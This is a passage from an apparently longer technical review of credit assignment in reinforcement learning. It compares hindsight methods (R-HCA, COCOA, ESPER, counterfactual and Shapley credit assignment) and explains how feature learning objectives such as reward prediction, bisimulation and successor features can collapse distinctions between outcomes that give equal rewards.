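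The correction, which Ramesh and colleagues call Reward Hindsight Credit Assignment (R-HCA), weights the immediate reward by hindsight too:

Σₐ ∇θ π(a | s) Σₖ [hₖ(a | s, rₖ) / π(a | s)] γᵏ rₖ, with k starting at 0

If the immediate reward does not depend on the action, the hindsight probability equals the policy's probability, so the ratio is 1 for every action and the term cancels. Subtracting 1 from the ratio, as COCOA does, would not change the result, because the slopes of the action probabilities sum to zero. The reward label avoids the earlier problem with states because an immediate reward is an outcome of the action, not the situation in which the agent chose it.

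Ramesh and colleagues proved that, for a single decision with an immediate reward, R-HCA never has more variance than COCOA. As in the theorem about labels, R-HCA averages over the actions that could have produced the reward. In a simulation of such a decision, two actions gave average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. When the policy chose them equally often, the variance of the estimates was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA.

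The proof also covers tasks where the only non-zero reward comes at the last step, but the result does not hold for every task. Ramesh and colleagues constructed a counterexample with three actions, all of which give an immediate reward of 1 before a later reward of −5 or −15. COCOA's extra term is pure noise there as well, but it happens to be negatively correlated with the noise from the later reward. The two partly cancel, so COCOA has a variance of 36.2, compared with 44.4 for R-HCA. This cancellation is less likely to matter when decisions with lasting effects and noisy rewards occur at different steps, because most of the noise then has nothing to cancel.

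### Where hindsight helps and where it loses

In the Umbrella task, R-HCA learned much faster than COCOA-reward when both had an exact hindsight model. It was also the fastest method when the agents had to learn the hindsight model from experience. COCOA-reward came second, ahead of three actor-critic agents that differed in how much they relied on estimated values. The agent that used the state label did no better than the actor-critic agents.

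Ramesh and colleagues designed a second task, Planned Catch, to vary the difficulty. A fruit falls down a grid 40 rows high and 5 columns wide, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom row. The agent gets +1 for a catch and −1 for a miss. The paddle locks after a set number of steps, and locking it earlier lengthens the delay between the last useful action and the result. Every step before the last also gives a meaningless reward of +κ or −κ.

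When noise was strong (κ = 1.5) and the paddle locked after 4 steps, the actor-critic agent failed almost completely, while R-HCA learned well. The actor-critic agent caught up when the paddle stayed free until the end. With weaker noise (κ = 0.5), it performed best at nearly every lock time. COCOA-reward did worse than R-HCA in most of the noisy settings. R-HCA's performance changed little across all these conditions, so it gained little when the task was easier.

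They also tested the methods on two standard control problems where useful feedback comes quickly. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. R-HCA, COCOA-reward and the actor-critic agent all came close to the best possible score, and the actor-critic agent learned slightly faster than the other two. In Lunar Lander, where the agent steers a spacecraft to the ground, the actor-critic agent learned faster and scored far higher than every hindsight method.

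Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the hindsight model could not explain the rewards in Lunar Lander because each one combines speed, tilt and contact between the legs and the ground. A change in reward might come from any of these, so the reward alone is a poor guide to the action that produced it. This hypothesis, which they did not test, is close to reward aliasing. However, the agent learned faster with the state label, which includes speed, tilt and leg contact, than with the reward label, but stopped improving at a similar score. This is evidence that ties are not the whole explanation.

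### Ties and delays in these tasks

The Umbrella and Planned Catch results do not show how R-HCA handles tied rewards, because in both tasks the reward value always distinguishes the final result from noise. In Umbrella, the final reward is ±0.02 and the noise is −0.08 or +0.12. In Planned Catch, the final reward is ±1 and the noise is ±0.5 or ±1.5.

CartPole is the one task with obvious ties, since the agent gets +1 at every step until the pole falls. Most of these ties are harmless because each +1 means the same thing, that the pole is still up. But the timing differs, and the pole still being up fifty steps after a push of the cart may be good evidence about the effect of that push, while one step is too soon to tell much.

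R-HCA can use that difference because its hindsight model receives the delay k as well as the state and the reward, whereas COCOA's model pools all delays. On a track where the treasure always comes a hundred steps after the key, and apples come only earlier, a reward at a delay of 100 must be the treasure. A model that receives the delay could assign the treasure a coefficient of +1 and the apples 0, even if all of them gave the same reward. This follows from the design, as Ramesh and colleagues did not run the tied version of the key task.

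The delay separates outcomes only if they arrive at different times. Suppose the treasure is equally likely to appear at any of ten delays, and at each delay there is also a 50% chance of an apple instead. At any one delay, the chance of a +1 is 60% with the key and 50% without it, or 55% on average. The coefficient is 0.60/0.55 − 1, or about 0.09, the same as for a model that doesn't use the delay. In this case, the agent needs a label that identifies the object. Ramesh and colleagues proved that R-HCA also works with learned features, as long as the reward can be calculated from the feature and the earlier state, but they tested only the version that uses the reward.

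## Returns that cannot tell luck from skill

Giving each object its own label does not help a learner that evaluates an episode by its return. Two episodes can have the same return because the agent chose well in one and was lucky in the other. Averaging over many episodes corrects this mistake because luck cancels out, but more data may not correct it for methods that infer the preceding action from the return.

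### Imitating the actions that came before a high return

Upside-down reinforcement learning predicts an action from a return, whereas most agents predict a return from an action. A network receives a state from a recorded episode and the return that followed, and learns to predict the action the agent took in that state. A person then asks for a high return, and the agent takes the action the network predicts. The Decision Transformer, from 2021, does this with a transformer that reads the recent states, actions and remaining returns.

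With unlimited data, the network's predictions follow Bayes' rule:

P(a | s, G) ∝ π_D(a | s) P(G | s, a)

π_D is the policy that produced the recordings. In a deterministic world, repeating the actions that led to a return produces that return again. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) showed that the method can fail badly when the world is random, with a gambling game as the example.

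In a small version of such a game, a safe action always pays +1. A gamble pays +5 or −15 with equal chance, so it averages −5. Suppose half the recorded episodes are safe and half are gambles. Every episode with a return of 5 is a gamble, so an agent asked for a return of 5 always gambles and averages −5. Training on more recordings only reinforces this choice.

Asking for a return of 1 would work, but only because the gamble never pays 1. Suppose there were also a second gamble that paid +1 or −11 with equal chance, and the recordings contained all three actions equally often. Two thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 would then come from the safe action, and a third from lucky wins on the second gamble. An agent asked for 1 would therefore take the second gamble a third of the time and average −1.

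### Grouping episodes by what the agent did

ESPER, the method that Paster and colleagues proposed, replaces each episode's return with the average return of similar episodes. It has three steps:

1. A network sorts the recorded episodes into clusters. Each cluster should help to predict the agent's actions, but not how the environment responds to them.
2. A second network learns the average return for each cluster, and this average becomes the new label for its episodes.
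3. A policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the state and the new label.

The first step uses an adversary, a network that tries to predict the next state from the history, the latest action and the cluster. If knowing the cluster improves its predictions, the cluster contains information about luck, and training changes the clusters to remove it. The aim is

P(next state | history, action, cluster) = P(next state | history, action)

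In the game with one gamble, three ways of clustering show why ESPER needs both requirements.

| Clusters | Predict the action? | Reveal luck? | Highest label | Average return when asked for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All episodes together | No | No | −2 | −2 |
| One for each return | Yes | Yes | 5 | −5 |
| One for each action | Yes | No | 1 | 1 |

If the network didn't have to predict actions, it could put every episode in one cluster. That cluster would contain no information about luck, but the policy could then only copy the mixture of actions in the recordings.

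Separating actions from luck is harder when the agent reacts to chance. Suppose that in the recorded episodes a coin lands before the agent moves, and the agent goes left after heads and right after tails. A cluster of episodes in which the agent went left would reveal that the coin landed heads, so the cluster has to represent the agent's rule instead of its move.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling game, Connect Four against an opponent that plays partly at random, and 2048, a sliding puzzle in which new tiles appear at random. In all three, ESPER achieved returns closer to those requested than ordinary return conditioning did. Its best performance was also higher overall than that of the value-based methods they tested.

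The size of the improvement is less certain, because the experiments used three random seeds and the reported scores for return conditioning in Connect Four disagree. One table gives 0.8, the text gives at most 0.2, and another table, for a simpler network, gives 0.24.

ESPER also depends on a strong adversary. If the adversary can't detect that a cluster contains mostly lucky episodes, the cluster's average return will be too high, and the policy will again choose actions that succeeded by luck. Paster and colleagues also proposed that an agent can reliably achieve what it is asked for only if the label is independent of the environment's randomness. In an appendix, they acknowledge an error that Yang and colleagues later found in this theory. Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, also removes information about random events from a learned feature.

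### Why crediting actions from the return can be biased

Return-conditioned hindsight credit assignment also works backwards from the return, but it uses the result to update a policy. The ordinary update compares the return with the average return from the state. Hindsight allows a better comparison, using the average return given information the agent learned later. But if that information is the return itself, the average equals the return, so the difference is always 0 and the agent learns nothing.

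Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, derived a correction for any later information Φ:

G − [π(a | s) / P(a | s, Φ)] V(s, Φ)

V(s, Φ) is the average return given the state and Φ. When Φ is the return G, the corrected advantage estimate becomes G × [1 − π(a | s) / P(a | s, G)], where P(a | s, G) is a hindsight model of the kind described in the previous section. The correction makes the update right on average only if Φ never rules out an action the policy might have taken.

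The gamble breaks that condition, because the safe action never produces a return of 5. If the agent chooses each action half the time, and a single parameter θ sets the probability of the safe one, the true gradient is 0.25 × [1 − (−5)] = 1.5. Only one action can produce each return, so the ratio is 0.5 and the formula halves every return.

| Action | Return | Share of episodes | Corrected value | Push on θ |
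|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | +0.25 |
| Gamble | 5 | 25% | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| Gamble | −15 | 25% | −7.5 | +3.75 |

The average update is 0.75, half the true gradient. Mesnard and colleagues also derived a formula that updates all actions together and does not need the condition, but in this game it gives the same updates as REINFORCE, so hindsight does not help.

Even when every return is possible after every action, errors in the learned hindsight probabilities cause bias, and the correction can increase the variance.

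### Using later information that the action did not affect

Mesnard and colleagues avoid the correction by making Φ independent of the action. The ratio is then 1, and the update uses G − V(s, Φ). They prove that this leaves the average update unchanged and that the mean square of G − V(s, Φ) is no larger than that of G − V(s), which uses the ordinary baseline.

They explain the idea with Alice, who plays football with strangers. She plays badly, but her teammate Megan is excellent and scores the winning goal. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and Alice expected an even game, the ordinary method compares the win with 0 and reinforces her mistakes by the full 1. Suppose the team wins 90% of its games with Megan, for an average of 0.8. Comparing the win with 0.8 leaves only 0.2 to reinforce. This comparison is fair because Alice's play did not affect how good Megan is.

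The gambling game gives a similar result if the agent sees the coin afterwards whether or not it gambled. On heads, the safe action pays 1 and the gamble pays 5, so the baseline is 3. On tails, the safe action pays 1 and the gamble pays −15, so the baseline is −7. The average push on θ is still 1.5, but its variance is 6.25, compared with 12.5 under the ordinary baseline.

However, if the coin is tossed only when the agent gambles, seeing the toss reveals the action. Mesnard and colleagues suggested, but did not test, having the agent learn a model of the hidden chance events and use it to draw an event that fits what happened. After a return of 5 it would draw heads, and after a safe choice it would draw heads or tails at random. If the model is exact, a single draw is independent of the action.

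In the version they tested, counterfactual credit assignment, one network learns to compute Φ from the episode, and another uses Φ to predict the return. A third predicts the action from Φ and the state, and training removes from Φ any information that makes this prediction better than the policy's own probabilities. COCOA also predicts past actions, but it uses the predictions to assign credit rather than to find information to remove.

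### Results on noisy rewards and the key task

In the first test, the agent sees a whole number from −10 to 10 and must choose the same number. Its reward is minus the squared error, plus random noise. It also receives a list of numbers that mixes information about the target, its choice and the noise. As the noise increased, an ordinary policy gradient method did much worse, while counterfactual credit assignment was largely unaffected.

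But at very low noise, the new method did worse than before. Its feature still contained a little information about the action, so the agent attributed some of its own success to chance. Performance dropped sharply when the researchers weakened the independence requirement.

Mesnard and colleagues also used a version of the key task in which the door pays 1 and each of ten apples pays either 1 or 10, with the value fixed for the episode. If the apples all have the same value, collecting them gives 10 or 100, so the door's reward is easy to miss. A feature that records the value of the apples explains most of the variation in return and contains no information about whether the agent took the key. They found that their method learned to open the door faster than an actor-critic agent, which needed about 3 billion steps to open it 80% of the time. Their method also beat hindsight methods that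 used the later state or the return.

In an easier version, every apple pays 1, the same as the door. The actor-critic agent and the new method both solved it despite the equal rewards. Neither identifies an outcome by its reward, and the apples added little noise once the agent collected them all. The two hindsight methods struggled even with the apples, perhaps because their learned probabilities were inaccurate.

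A third test mixes up to six tasks in one episode, with delayed rewards that are large for some tasks and small for others. Counterfactual credit assignment solved all the tasks within 500 million steps. After 2 billion steps, the actor-critic agent had learned only the tasks with large rewards. The results for this test and the key task are medians over ten seeds.

### Opposite requirements for the learned feature

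ESPER removes information about chance from its learned feature, while counterfactual credit assignment removes information about the agent's choice. In the gambling game, "the agent gambled" is a good feature for ESPER because it identifies the choice without revealing the coin. "The coin landed heads" is useful for counterfactual credit assignment if the agent always sees the coin. A return of 5 is unsuitable for either method because it reveals both the choice and the coin.

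The two methods also fail differently. If ESPER's clusters still contain information about luck, the agent expects too much from a gamble. If the other method's feature contains information about the action, the agent attributes the results of its own choices to chance and may stop learning. Both methods need a second training target, which is predicting actions in ESPER and returns in the other method, because a feature with no information would pass either independence test.

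### Replaying an episode with the same luck

A simulator lets researchers compare actions without learning such a feature. In *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, Li, Lee and Bareinboim replay an episode with some of its actions changed and measure the difference in return. They test this method on SkillLuck, a 100-step problem with two branches. The agent's first action chooses the branch. The only other action that affects the reward is the last one on the skill branch, which earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. On the luck branch, a coin toss near the start decides the reward, which the researchers scale so that a lucky win has the same discounted return as a skilful one.

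For an agent that has learned the correct last action, the skill branch is worth twice as much as the luck branch. An agent that acts at random wins half the time on either branch, so its average returns don't favor the skill branch until it starts to learn the last action.

According to the researchers, earlier methods fail to assign the right credit here for several reasons:

- Methods based on discounted rewards and values give more credit to actions close to the reward, whether or not they caused it. The advantage correctly gives the last action on the luck branch no credit, but does not give the first action more credit for choosing skill.
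- Sequence models such as the Decision Transformer, and RUDDER, which credits each step with the change in a predicted return, mix the agent's influence with the environment's randomness.
- Hindsight credit based on the later state cannot separate the branches, because both end with the same observation.
- Hindsight methods in general, including COCOA and counterfactual credit assignment, consider one action at a time and miss its combined effect with later actions.

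Whether the complaint about the advantage is fair depends on what credit should mean. For an agent that acts at random, choosing the skill branch makes no difference to the average return, so an advantage of 0 is correct. The researchers, however, want credit to reflect what the choice made possible in a particular episode. They also prove that their credits give the same average policy update as ordinary returns, so any gain in learning must come from lower variance or from how the agent uses its episodes.

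To calculate the credits, the method replaces a random subset of an episode's actions with new choices from a baseline policy, usually the agent's own. It reuses the recorded result wherever the state and action are unchanged. It then divides the change in return among the actions using Shapley values, a game theory method that averages each participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could join.

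For a successful skill episode under a random policy, replacing the last action lowers the average return from 1 to 0.5. Replacing only the first action lowers it to 0.75, because half the time the agent moves to the luck branch, which is worth 0.5. Replacing both lowers it to 0.5. If we replace the last action before the first, the last accounts for the whole drop of 0.5 and the first for none of it. In the other order, each accounts for 0.25. Averaging the two orders gives 0.125 to the first action and 0.375 to the last.

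On the luck branch, with the coin held fixed, the last action gets 0 credit. The first action gets +0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss, which average 0. A skilful win therefore gives the first action more credit than an average episode on the luck branch, but less than a lucky win does. A failed episode on the skill branch gives the first action −0.125, so under a random policy its credit averages 0 on that branch too, which matches the advantage.

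### How well the replay method learns

The researchers combined these credits with PPO, a common actor-critic method that limits the size of each policy change. They also added a memory that replays the parts of episodes with the largest credits. They ran SkillLuck with 50 seeds and counted a run as successful if the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time where the choice mattered, for 200 episodes in a row.

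Without noise, several earlier methods did as well as the new one or better. With noise of standard deviation 3 added to every reward, the new method had the highest success rate, and ordinary PPO and REINFORCE failed. The paper reports these success rates only in a graph. In a related problem, only the first of 100 actions matters and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The new method succeeded there in all 1,000 runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO.

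In these tests, the new method plays each episode twice, which doubles the simulated steps per episode, but it needs at most a quarter as many episodes. In a task where the agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row while resisting small immediate rewards, it was the only method that still worked on chains longer than about ten to fifteen steps. However, it replayed each episode 16 times there and lost its advantage when the researchers counted every simulated step. The credits were also not enough in that task without the replay memory.

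These problems are small and tabular, and the researchers leave tests on Atari games and simulated robots to future work. They state that no method in their comparison had extra access to the simulator, but they also list their method's need for a simulator that can return to earlier states as a limitation. An agent that learns only from recorded episodes, as ESPER does, cannot go back to an earlier state and run the alternatives.

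## Which training objectives keep outcomes apart in a learned representation

An agent that cannot replay an episode has to learn from its record of what happened, so it matters whether the features in that record distinguish an apple from a treasure. A neural network learns its features by reducing a measure of error, called its training objective. The test for each common objective is whether an apple and a treasure that both give a reward of 1 still have different features after training. Losing that difference because the objective did not require the network to keep it is called representation collapse.

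### Predicting the reward

COCOA-feature gets its outcome features from a network that predicts rewards. The last layer of such a network usually computes

r̂(x) = w · φ(x) + b

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of outcome x, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. If the network correctly predicts a reward of 1 for both objects, then

w · [φ(apple) − φ(treasure)] = 0

The difference between the two feature vectors must therefore be at right angles to w, but it can have any length, including zero. For example, with w = (1, 0) and b = 0, the features could be (1, 0.5) for the apple and (1, −0.5) for the treasure, or (1, 0) for both.

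The prediction error changes a feature vector only in the direction of w. In this example, the second entries keep the values set by the network's random starting weights, so they are unlikely to be equal. This fits the claim by Meulemans and colleagues that outcomes with equal rewards have features that are "likely different". But nothing in the objective preserves this difference, as with a recurrent network's leftover trace of the red or blue room.

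Many networks also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. Suppose each outcome has its own weights, so that decay directly shrinks its features by 0.1% per update. The reward error keeps the first entries near 1 but doesn't affect the second entries, so the gap between the second entries falls from 1 to 0.37 after 1,000 updates and to 0.007 after 5,000. If the decay is ten times weaker, the gap takes about ten times as long to shrink by the same amount.

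### Neural collapse

Researchers first described this kind of merging in classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories. Late in training, the last-layer features of all the examples in a category converge on a single point. Papyan, Han and Donoho named this neural collapse in 2020. A network that only has to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 0 is in effect a classifier with two categories, and apples and treasures fall in the same one.

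Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression*, found a similar effect in regression, where a network predicts quantities instead of categories. They analysed a simplified model in which the last-layer features can take any values. Training minimises the squared prediction error plus penalties on the size of the features and of the last-layer weights. For a single target y with average ȳ, the best features are

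φ(x) = k (y(x) − ȳ) w

where k is a positive constant. Every feature vector is on the line through w, and its position on the line depends only on the target. If the target is the reward, an apple and a treasure with equal rewards have identical features. Without the penalties, the best solutions can include any amount of variation at right angles to w.

In the same model, all the features can shrink to zero when rewards are rare. If the product of the two penalty strengths is greater than the variance of the target, the best solution sets w and all the features to zero and always predicts the average. Suppose both penalties have a strength of 0.1, so their product is 0.01. A reward of 1 that arrives half the time has a variance of 0.25, so the network learns to predict it. A reward of 1 that arrives on one step in a hundred has a variance of 0.0099, so the features are all zero, even for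 telling rewarded outcomes from unrewarded ones.

Andriopoulos and colleagues tested real networks on six datasets, in which the targets were robot actions, a car's speed and steering, or a person's age. The features collapsed with a small amount of weight decay, but not without it. In the two datasets where the target was a single number, the features collapsed towards a line.

*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025), a follow-up by much the same group, proved that with any nonzero penalties, however weak, the leftover part of the features disappears from the best solution. The result describes where training ends up and does not cover how quickly it gets there.

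The evidence on how quickly features collapse is mixed. In *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, Rangamani and Unal (2026) found that collapse began only after the errors on training and test data had levelled off. One of their networks, which imitated a simulated swimming robot, collapsed within about 7,000 updates. Andriopoulos and colleagues found that the last-layer features occupied fewer and fewer dimensions throughout training, even in networks that never fully collapsed. Stopping training early may therefore preserve a distinction, but the prediction error does not show when that distinction is about to disappear.

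Collapse also has causes other than weight decay. Andriopoulos and colleagues saw more of it in deeper networks and with strong dropout, which switches off units at random during training. Very mild dropout reduced it. On two of their hardest tasks, the features collapsed even without weight decay.

Rangamani and Unal showed that collapse also occurs before the last layer, mostly in the layers closest to the output. They define a collapsed layer as one that contains information only about the target. A designer could therefore take outcome features from an earlier layer, which is more likely to separate the apple from the treasure. Those features would also contain more irrelevant detail.

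The two groups disagree about whether collapse helps prediction. Rangamani and Unal report that collapsed networks have similar training and test errors, and they take this as a sign that collapse helps networks generalise. Andriopoulos and colleagues compared networks with different amounts of collapse on five robot datasets and found higher test errors in the collapsed ones. They attribute the higher errors to features with fewer dimensions than the targets. Both findings can be right, because a network's training and test errors can be similar even when both are high.

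That problem does not arise when the target is a single reward, because features on a line are enough to predict one number. But if the position on that line represents only the reward, an apple and a treasure with the same reward have the same features.

None of these experiments trained a network to predict rewards, so we can only infer that their results apply to COCOA-feature. The penalty on the weights of its reward network could have had this effect, but in the tied-reward test the apples and the treasure had different average rewards, which kept the two apart anyway.

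### Predicting the value

A network that predicts values usually has a linear last layer too, so its objective also preserves only the part of the features along w. But its target includes later reward. If the agent can collect more reward after an apple than after a treasure, the two have different values and need different features. Their values are equal if the episode ends after either one, and the features can then merge.

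Temporal-difference learning has a further problem when rewards are rare. Suppose the agent has never received a reward, and the network's value for some state is w · φ with b = 0. If the episode ends at the next step, the target is 0, and an update with step size α changes the features to

φ − α (w · φ) w

With α = 0.1 and a w of length 1, each update shrinks φ's component along w by 10%. States further from the end take longer to lose this component, but they lose it too because their correct value is also 0. Weight decay can then remove the rest of φ.

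*Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) analyses this effect in a simplified setting with very small updates. When all rewards are 0, training pushes the features to zero in every direction that the output weights use, so more outputs mean more lost directions. The paper predicts especially severe collapse in QR-DQN, an agent that estimates many points of the return distribution instead of only the average. Extra outputs help keep outcomes distinct when their targets differ, but here every target is 0.

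According to the thesis *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), the features of agents in sparse-reward environments collapse into a small number of dimensions as the network overfits to predicting zero everywhere. An agent can recover, but its policy doesn't improve until then. The thesis proposes a remedy called InFeR, which trains the network to stay able to compute linear functions of its initial features. This preserves distinctions that a randomly initialised network happens to make, whether or not they matter for the task.

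Later papers track collapse with the effective rank, an estimate of how many independent directions the features use. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares an ordinary deep Q-learning agent with one trained by the paper's new method on a small version of the game *Breakout*. The ordinary agent took about 40 million steps to reach a high rank, while the other reached one very early. The new method's lead in score was also largest during those 40 million steps. The paper notes that this timing does not prove that low rank caused the slower learning.

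*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (2026) examines actor-critic agents that make many updates for each step in the environment. In 204 of 234 runs, the critic's effective rank was highest before training began. But low rank and runaway values, a common failure in such agents, did not always occur together. On a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, about three quarters of the critic's units were dormant, yet the values did not diverge. On a hopping robot, the check for divergence flagged a run in a setting that did not meet the paper's definition of collapse.

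Effective rank is also an indirect measure of whether features separate particular outcomes. Two dimensions are enough to separate an apple from a treasure, and features that store random noise can have a high rank without separating the two.

### Bisimulation

Bisimulation treats two states as the same if they give equal rewards and lead to equivalent states, whatever they look like. A bisimulation metric turns this into a distance, so that states can be nearly the same. For an agent that follows a fixed policy, the distance between states x and y is

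d(x, y) = |r(x) − r(y)| + γ W(next states of x, next states of y)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance d over all the ways to pair up the two sets of possible next states. If each state has only one possible next state, W is the distance d between those two next states.

Suppose an apple and a treasure both give a reward of 1 and end the episode. With γ = 0.9, the distance between them is |1 − 1| + 0.9 × 0 = 0. If the treasure instead leads to a further reward of 1, the distance is |1 − 1| + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. The next table compares these two pairs with a third that has equal values but different rewards.

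| First outcome | Second outcome | Values | Bisimulation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| pays 1, then ends | pays 1, then ends | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| pays 1, then ends | pays 1, then 1 more | 1 and 1.9 | 0.9 |
| pays 0.9, then ends | pays 0, then 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 1.8 |

The bisimulation distance between two states is at least as large as the difference in their values, so merging states at distance 0 never combines states with different values. The last row shows that bisimulation also separates some states with equal values.

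The metric is designed to merge the first pair. An agent driving a car does not need to distinguish two identical roads under different clouds, and an encoder that merges them has less to learn. But the encoder also merges any two outcomes that differ only in ways that don't affect the current rewards.

Bisimulation is a poor source of labels for credit assignment. In the key task, the treasure gives a reward of 1 and nothing follows it. If an agent without the key finds an apple at the last spot, that apple also gives a reward of 1 with no reward after it, so its bisimulation distance from the treasure is 0. The same apple found by an agent with the key is at a positive distance from both, because the treasure comes next. A label for assigning credit should instead separate the treasure from the apples and group the apples together.

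The distance also shrinks with delay. With γ = 0.9, the distance between having the key and not having it is 1 at the door, about 0.35 ten steps before it, and only about 0.00003 a hundred steps before it. A small error in a learned distance could hide a difference that small.

### Learning a bisimulation metric from images

Deep Bisimulation for Control, which Amy Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, applied this idea to camera images. It trains an encoder so that the distance between two feature vectors matches an estimate of the bisimulation distance. The estimate comes from comparing the two rewards and the next feature vectors that a learned model predicts. In tests on simulated robots with unrelated videos playing in the background, it did better than methods that reconstruct the image.

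Sparse rewards cause trouble for this method too. If every reward so far has been 0, the target distance between two states is γ times the distance between their successors. With γ = 0.9, each full round of updates shrinks the largest distance by at least 10%, so after 50 rounds at most about 0.5% of it remains. An encoder that gives every image the same features then has zero error. Identical features are correct for an environment that never gives a reward, but they are a bad start for an agent that has yet to find one.

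Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong (2021), in *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning*, identified two sources of trouble. The size of the feature vectors depends unstably on the rewards when these are sparse, and the learned model of the environment has too few constraints. They proposed three remedies:

- They limit the size of the feature vectors.
- They add intrinsic rewards, which the agent generates for itself, for example when it reaches an unfamiliar state.
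- They regularise the feature space.

The resulting agent coped better with sparse rewards and solved control tasks with visual distractions on which earlier methods failed. Intrinsic rewards also change which outcomes have the same total reward. If the agent finds a treasure less familiar than an apple, their total rewards differ and the distance between them is positive, though this difference may disappear as the treasure becomes familiar.

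*Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) replaces the difference between actual rewards with the difference between predicted rewards. The paper proves that states with a true reward of 0 then stay a positive distance apart on average, as long as the predictions contain random error. For example, if the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, two predictions for equal rewards differ by about 0.11 on average. These differences prevent total collapse, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are useful, because random errors could separate two views of one apple as easily as an apple from a treasure.

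*Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) is a large study of learned metrics in environments with distracting noise, mostly using simulated robots that have to move around. It recommends that new metrics work well alongside self-prediction (explained below) and normalisation, which keeps the scale of the features steady, and that they add benefits beyond those two. This suggests that an agent that already uses both is the right baseline for judging whether a metric helps.

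The study also recommends measuring how well an encoder filters out noise, because final scores alone do not show this. The study covers continuous control with one main learning algorithm, so its conclusions may not apply to games with discrete actions.

### Successor features

Successor features keep the description of an outcome separate from its reward. The method, which André Barreto and colleagues introduced in 2017, assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of features:

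r(x) = w · φ(x)

The successor features of an action are the discounted sum of the features the agent can expect after taking it:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here φ₁ describes the outcome of the action itself, φ₂ the next outcome, and so on. The action value is then

q(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a)

The first section used the vectors (1, 0) for an apple and (0, 1) for a treasure. With w = (1, 1), both give a reward of 1 but have different features. In the key task with ten spots, the successor features ψ are then (5, 1) for taking the key and (5, 0) for leaving it. If the rewards change, the agent can reuse ψ with a new w, although the best policy may also change.

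The agent can also use these vectors to assign credit. Dividing the entries for taking the key by the policy's averages, (5, 0.5), and subtracting 1 gives the same contribution coefficients as before, 0 for apples and +1 for the treasure. Meulemans and colleagues point out this connection and note that temporal-difference learning could estimate the coefficients this way, but they used the connection only to calculate the exact coefficients for their analysis.

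All of this depends on φ separating the outcomes, but the reward equation also holds if φ(x) is the reward itself and w = 1. Both outcomes then have a feature of 1, and ψ is an ordinary action value. A designer can avoid this by choosing φ by hand, but then has to know in advance which outcomes matter.

If the network learns φ as well, collapse becomes easy. Temporal-difference learning trains the successor features to satisfy

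ψ(s, a) = φ₁ + γψ(s′, a′)

where s′ and a′ are the next state and action. In a task that never ends, a network can satisfy this perfectly by giving every outcome the same features. With γ = 0.9, if φ is always (1, 1) and ψ is always (10, 10), then both sides equal (10, 10). Setting everything to zero also works, even in tasks that end.

*Learning Successor Features the Simple Way* (2024) avoids this in the following way:

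1. The encoder scales every φ to length 1.
2. The network learns φ and ψ by reducing the error in the action value w · ψ, not the error in ψ itself.
3. A separate reward-prediction error trains w and leaves the features unchanged, because learning φ and w together can be unstable.

The fixed length rules out features of all zeros, but every outcome could still have the same features, such as (1, 0). The action-value error prevents this whenever different states have different values. However, it constrains only w · ψ, so an apple and a treasure with the same reward and the same future can still have the same features. Until the agent finds a reward, the action-value error does not even prevent all outcomes from having the same features.

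Training on several reward functions gives stronger protection. If a treasure gives a reward of 1 in one task and 3 in another, while an apple gives 1 in both, a network that predicts both rewards needs different features for the two outcomes. Adding reward functions doesn't help if each one rewards apples and treasures equally. Similarly, when Rangamani and Unal trained a network on four nearly identical measurements of a program's running time, its features collapsed to one dimension instead of four.

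### Reconstructing the image

An encoder can also learn from observations, which differ even when the rewards are the same. In reconstruction, a second network, called a decoder, is trained to rebuild the camera image from the features. The decoder can draw an apple in the right place only if the features show that the object is an apple and not a treasure.

But the encoder can leave out small objects, like the lamp in the earlier memory example. Suppose apples and treasures are equally common and differ by 1 in each of 16 pixels. If the features don't record which object is present, the decoder minimizes its squared error by drawing the average of the two. Each of the 16 pixels is then off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 16 × 0.25 = 4. Suppose also that 3,000 background pixels brighten and darken together, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Leaving out their brightness gives an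 average squared error of 3,000 × 0.01 = 30. A linear encoder with room for only one number should therefore store the brightness instead of the object, because this reduces the error more.

More features would make room for both, but a moving video in the background can use up many of them. The Distracting Control Suite, a benchmark from 2021, tests agents by changing the background, colours and camera position in simulated robot tasks. In its tests, the image-based methods of the time did poorly, and they did worse as the distractions became more complex.

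### Contrasting one moment with others

Contrastive learning compares images without rebuilding them. The encoder receives two altered copies of an image, such as two different crops, along with images from other moments. It learns to give the two copies similar features and the other images different ones. A common form of the error is

−log [exp(φ(x) · φ(x⁺)) / Σⱼ exp(φ(x) · φ(xⱼ))]

where x and x⁺ are the two copies and the sum runs over x⁺ and all the other images.

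Contrastive training keeps an apple and a treasure apart in the representation if the difference between them helps to pick out the right image. Finding one image among 256 takes only eight yes-or-no facts, since 2⁸ = 256. If the background video supplies all eight, the encoder can find the right image without encoding the object. Sampling some of the other images from moments with the same background would make the background less useful.

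The choice of alterations also affects what the encoder keeps. If the designer changes colours at random, the encoder learns to ignore colour. This does little harm if the treasure and the apple differ in shape, but training would merge them if they differed only in colour.

### Predicting the next features

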